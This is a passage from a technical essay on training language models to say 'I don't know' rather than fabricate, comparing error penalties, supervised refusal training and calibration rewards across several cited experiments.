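The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, so a rate of 57% doesn't mean that 57% of Fable 5.2's answers are wrong. Ignoring partly right answers, Fable 5.2 attempts about 91 questions in 100 and gets 12 wrong, or 13% of its attempts. A model that got 20 right and 3 wrong and declined 77 would also be wrong on 13% of its attempts, but its hallucination rate would be 3 ÷ 80, or about 4%. The rate can even rise when a model improves, because learning the answers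 to questions it used to decline shrinks the denominator.

Artificial Analysis earlier recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined almost every question. Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% is more impressive if it also answers many questions correctly. Its net score is at most 64, so its accuracy at that setting can't be much above 65%. If its accuracy were 50%, Carbon would get about 2% of questions wrong and would be a better choice than Fable 5.2 for anyone whose λ is above about 3.

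The results in Anthropic's system card are consistent with part of this. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers than its predecessor but also more wrong ones. It is an earlier model and was tested on different questions, but it shows the same combination of wide knowledge and frequent guessing. OpenAI's tests of false reports by GPT-6 Astra concern coding and failed searches, so they are not evidence for or against a score for factual recall.

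None of the three companies seems to have said publicly whether it trains its released models with an error penalty or a score for stated confidence. OpenAI has published research on why rewards encourage guessing and has experimented with confessions, but this doesn't show that it trains its products with such rewards. The scores can't settle the question either, because a low hallucination rate could come from an error penalty, from fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know", or from an instruction in the prompt. Similarly, GPT-5's good calibration on SimpleQA doesn't show which stage of training produced it. Finding out would require comparing the same model trained with and without the reward, as researchers have done with small open models.

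## When does correction work better than punishment?

A penalty that makes one answer less likely makes others more likely, but it doesn't specify which ones. Suppose a model gives false answer A 60% of the time, false answer B 30% and "I don't know" 10%. If a penalty removed A and the other two answers shared its probability in proportion to their own, the model would give B 75% of the time and "I don't know" only 25%. Fine-tuning on "I don't know" as the target would lower the probability of both A and B.

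The experiments favour correction less strongly than this basic argument suggests, because most rewards reinforce good responses as well as discouraging bad ones, and target answers can teach unintended habits.

### Where the lost probability goes

A model gives each possible output i a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

πᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ)

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives how a penalty changes these scores. Apart from a factor that affects only the size of the step, the penalty lowers the penalised output's score by 1 minus its probability and raises every other output's score by that output's own probability. Fine-tuning on a target instead raises the target's score by 1 minus its probability and lowers every other output's score by that output's own probability.

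| Change in score | A (60%) | B (30%) | "I don't know" (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise A | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Fine-tune on "I don't know" | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |

B starts out three times as likely as "I don't know", and this ratio grows because B's score rises more. If training keeps penalising A alone in small steps, then by the time A has fallen to about 4%, B has reached 90% and "I don't know" has fallen to 7%, below where it started.

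*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that when training penalises an output, the lost probability goes mostly to the most likely alternative. It calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it is stronger when the penalised output was already unlikely. Penalising a rare mistake can therefore make a common mistake more frequent. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences.

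The formula also pushes less against a wrong answer when the model is more confident in it. The push is 0.4 when the model gives the answer a 60% probability, but only 0.01 at 99%. Zhu and colleagues count this as an advantage, because most of the near-certain tokens in a wrong answer are harmless, such as ordinary grammar. But it is a drawback when the model is confident in a fabrication. Training on a target answer avoids this problem, because the target's score rises fastest when the model gives it almost no probability.

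In practice, though, training would also penalise B whenever the model wrote it. With λ = 1, both false answers receive a reward of −1 and "I don't know" receives 0. The average reward here is −0.9, and the average change in each output's score is its probability multiplied by its reward minus the average reward. The changes are −0.06 for A, −0.03 for B and +0.09 for "I don't know", so training moves the model towards abstention.

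A penalty can be enough when the model already produces an acceptable response some of the time, but it works badly when there are many ways to be wrong. If a model is guessing a birthday at random, ruling out one wrong date raises the chance of the right one only from 1/365 to 1/364.

Correction should work best when the main alternative to a wrong answer is the right one. Wei and colleagues tested their error-penalty model on questions that name both candidates, such as which of two things is larger. Errors fell from 40% in the untrained model to 17%, and correct answers rose from 50% to 69%, so most of the eliminated errors became right answers. On CRAG as a whole, about two-thirds of the eliminated errors became abstentions instead. This fits the prediction, but the percentages imply only about a hundred such two-candidate questions, and the reward also reinforced right answers directly.

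### Rewards against supervised refusals

Wei and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison of the first and fourth views. They trained the same models with either an error penalty of λ = 1 or supervised refusal training, which made "I don't know" the target answer for questions the model couldn't answer. The table shows results averaged over four sets of questions.

| Model | Retrieved documents | Refusal training: correct | Wrong | Error penalty: correct | Wrong |
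|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 40.1% | 48.8% | 44.4% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 19.9% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 37.7% | 35.6% | 37.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 9.8% | 11.3% | 18.6% | 12.9% |

The wide gap in the first row is partly due to the two methods' different thresholds for declining to answer. The supervised labels used "I don't know" only when all 256 attempts had failed, while the error penalty set the threshold at 0.5. A supervised method with a similar threshold would have declined more often and made fewer errors.

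The last row is a fairer comparison because the error rates are similar. The model trained with the penalty got nearly twice as many questions right as the supervised model. It answered 59% of the questions it attempted correctly, against 46% for the supervised model. That is good evidence for the reward, although the supervised targets contained answers without reasoning, which may have held that model back.

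One explanation is that supervised labels are fixed while the model changes. *KARL* (2026) argues that models given supervised refusal training memorise patterns of refusal instead of learning when to refuse, and that the labels have to be remade for every model. Wei and colleagues found some support for this when they added fixed labels to their reward, giving a full point for "I don't know" on questions marked as beyond the model's knowledge. Errors stayed at 19%, and correct answers fell from 44% to 42%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the labels went out of date as training changed what the model could answer.

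Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse responses, so it combines correction with punishment. With DPO on a fixed set of pairs, the Llama model was wrong 51% of the time. Collecting new pairs from the current model after each round reduced errors to 32% by the third round, but they rose to 43% in the fourth. GRPO, which trains on new responses throughout, reached 19%. Part of GRPO's advantage may therefore come from using the model's current outputs rather than from punishment.

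### Where supervised training is better calibrated

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in a study of calibration, *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They trained three Qwen3 models on 500 examples each of common-sense questions and content moderation, using either supervised fine-tuning on the right option or GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. They took the probability of the option the model chose as its confidence. The table averages the three models over four test sets, two of which were new to the models.

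| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 0.18 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.2% | 0.06 |
| GRPO, right-or-wrong reward | 86.0% | 0.13 |
| GRPO with the repair below | 86.3% | 0.09 |

A model that was 86% accurate and always 100% confident would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.14. The model trained with GRPO had an ECE of 0.13, so it had learnt almost nothing about its own uncertainty. Its ECE was lower than the untrained model's mainly because it got more answers right.

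To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each training question from the untrained models. Between 95% and almost 100% of the responses gave the chosen option a probability above 0.99, so GRPO had very few responses with lower confidence to reinforce. The researchers then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different option. The model switched to that option at least 92% of the time, still with a probability close to 1. The final token evidently copies the reasoning's conclusion and carries little information about whether that conclusion is right.

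The supervised models answered without reasoning, so they didn't have this problem. Their training also minimised the log score, −ln π for the right option, which is a proper scoring rule. The comparison therefore tests the second view against a right-or-wrong reward more than it tests correction against punishment. It doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning would beat RLCR, which also scores confidence.

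The fix combines the two approaches by training the reasoning with GRPO and only the final token with a supervised target. The target gives the model's chosen option 100% probability if it is right, and gives every option equal probability if it is wrong. The correct option isn't used as the target after a wrong answer because the model would then learn to write reasoning for one option and choose another.

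This target isn't quite proper. With k options and a probability p of being right, the average target for the chosen option is p + (1 − p)/k. For a yes-or-no decision with p = 0.6, that is 0.8, so even a model that learned the target perfectly would be overconfident. The repaired models remained less well calibrated than the supervised ones on the two-option moderation sets, but were better calibrated on one of the common-sense sets, where k is larger and the distortion smaller.

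A supervised stage can also help a model whose training already scores its confidence. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned their mathematics model on written analyses before RLCR. On five sets of questions from other subjects, this warm-up lowered the ECE from 0.25 to 0.18 and raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.66, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the model forgot some of what it knew.

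### Learning only from mistakes

Zhu and colleagues found that training on wrong answers alone can work very well, although it ought to work poorly if penalties only move probability between existing answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems, sampling eight responses to each. One version learned only from right responses and another only from wrong ones. The table shows how often the model solved a test problem in one attempt and how often at least one of 256 attempts was right.

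| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| GRPO, right and wrong responses | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Right responses only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Wrong responses, plus right ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Training with penalties alone nearly matched GRPO when the model had one attempt, and unlike GRPO, it didn't reduce the model's chance of finding a solution in 256 attempts. Training only on correct responses made the model repeat solutions it had already found and lose others.

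This is largely because the untrained model could already solve 97% of the problems within 256 attempts (top row), so suppressing wrong solutions usually left a right one to take their place. Zhu and colleagues describe the penalties as refining existing knowledge. They also report that performance declined when training on wrong responses alone continued for hundreds of steps, but not when right responses were included with a small weight.

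Later studies found the result harder to reproduce. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested three models. Penalising wrong responses alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but less than training on both right and wrong responses. It damaged the reasoning of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and pushed Qwen3-8B-Base towards garbled text. When trained on right responses alone, Qwen3-8B-Base learned for a while to guess answers without working them out.

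In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for what separates the successes from the failures. They compared mathematics with SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that neither of their models could solve at first.

| Model and test | Before training | Both kinds | Wrong only | Right only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40.8% | 71.0% | 68.7% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, logic puzzles | 1.5% | 42.6% | 1.5% | 24.8% |
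| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.5% | 38.6% | 36.9% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, logic puzzles | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 13.0% |

On the puzzles, the models learned nothing from penalties alone but a good deal from their few chance successes. Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that training only on mistakes works when the model is already capable at the task. Their evidence is strong where models are very capable or very weak at the task, but less clear in between. They class Llama as weak at mathematics, yet it learned slightly more there from its wrong answers than from its right ones.

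All of these experiments concern reasoning, and none rewarded abstention or measured calibration. A model that stops making one mistake in algebra can often work out the right answer, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning. So the experiments can't show that penalties alone would stop fabrication, though they do undermine the claim that a model can learn only from examples of what to do.

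### Four possible conditions

A trainer must know the right answer to correct a factual error, but knowing it doesn't guarantee that correction will work. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on true answers without retrieved documents, its average error rate rose from 53% to 75%, and its correct answers fell from 32% to 25%. A trainer who knows only that an answer is wrong can still penalise it or supply "I don't know" as the target.

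None of these studies varied how often the supplied corrections were wrong. The nearest test, in *Mirage or Method?*, used random rewards. Qwen's accuracy in mathematics still rose from 40.8% to 57.5%, while Llama's fell from 32.5% to 26.8%. It is not known whether capable models would tolerate bad corrections equally well.

A second possible condition, with much more evidence behind it, is that the model holds the relevant knowledge. When documents in the prompt supplied the facts, the same fine-tuning on true answers raised Llama's errors only from 54% to 59%, and its correct answers rose too. This agrees with the experiments by Kang and colleagues and by Gekhman and colleagues on fine-tuning with unfamiliar facts. But knowledge also makes penalties work better, as the results in mathematics show, so it doesn't by itself favour correction. If the model lacks a skill, successful examples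 clearly work better than penalties, but if it lacks a fact, a target answer that admits ignorance is safer than one that supplies the fact.

Corrections might also work better when they resemble the model's own writing. Wei and colleagues' refusal training nearly destroyed Llama's mathematical ability, but training on targets in the model's own words preserved it. Those targets did less for honesty. When the models were given retrieved documents, Qwen made fewer errors with this method than with refusal training (30% against 36%), but Llama made more (54% against 49%). There is therefore good evidence that familiar wording protects other abilities, but the idea that it teaches better judgement is mostly inference. A cleaner test would compare the same correction in the model's own wording and in someone else's.

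*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work in which models learned much more from near misses than from random errors. Editing only the one false claim in an otherwise sound answer would apply this finding, because the original and edited versions would differ only where the model went wrong. This is a promising way to correct fabrications, but the cited work is about reasoning.

The evidence most clearly supports using correction when the model does not already sample an acceptable alternative, because a reward cannot reinforce a response that never appears. If the model does sample one, a reward can reinforce it and a correction adds less. In the mathematics experiment by Jha and colleagues described earlier, Granite-3.3-2B almost never abstained before training and never did so afterwards. They used the same rewards, including −0.25 for abstaining, on medical questions that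 listed "I don't know" as an option, and the model abstained 6.6% of the time before training and 7% afterwards. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0 on the medical questions increased abstentions to 78%, so the reward had a large effect when the model already abstained some of the time. The two experiments differ in subject as well as starting rate, so this is an imperfect test, but the results match both the softmax calculation and the failure of penalties on the logic puzzles.

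### Correction first, penalties later

If a model hasn't learned an alternative to the behaviour being penalised, a developer can introduce one with supervised examples, then use a reward to teach the model when to use it. *Abstain-R1* (2026) follows this order with a three-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning it on worked examples of abstention before training it with GRPO.

In Jha and colleagues' experiments, the first stage introduced abstention on open-ended mathematics but also did lasting damage to accuracy. In one series, they fine-tuned Granite on labels based on its own errors, then applied reinforcement learning with many different rewards for abstaining. At a reward of −0.95, which made abstaining almost as bad as being wrong, the excess refusals disappeared and the model abstained only 5% of the time. It still got just 25% of the problems right, about half the untrained model's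 score, and no reward in the series brought it above 32%.

The first stage was unnecessary where the model already abstained. On the medical questions, reinforcement learning alone gave 46% correct answers and 46% wrong ones. Starting with labels based on the model's errors gave 47% and 45%, and starting with random labels gave 39% and 40%.

Supervised examples of refusal also have a weaker effect than their number suggests. Zhang and colleagues trained models to search Wikipedia. When refusals made up 10%, 20% and 30% of the fine-tuning examples, the model refused 11%, 13% and 11% of test questions, respectively. The refusal rate changed far more when they instead added unanswerable questions to reinforcement learning, rising from 6% to 29% to 52%, while correct answers fell from 48% to 31%. In that study, supervised examples were more useful for teaching the model to search before it was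 given any reward for refusing.

Zhu and colleagues suggest the reverse order, starting with penalties alone because they preserve a variety of solutions, then moving to ordinary reinforcement learning, but they did not test this. Mixing penalties and rewards throughout training has more support, both from their own version with a small weight on right answers and from Tang and colleagues, who got the best results on unseen problems when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones.

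When training for honesty, the first stage could probably be much lighter than in Jha and colleagues' experiments. Once a model says "I don't know" in 5% of its responses, about a third of GRPO groups of eight contain that reply, which should be often enough for reward-based training to take over from fine-tuning. Jha and colleagues now suggest using "I don't know" in 10% to 20% of the targets when the labels are random, down from 30%. For labels based on the model's errors, they suggest 20% to 30%, down from about 60%. A developer could also stop fine-tuning as soon as the reply appears regularly, and check that the model still solves the problems it could solve before.
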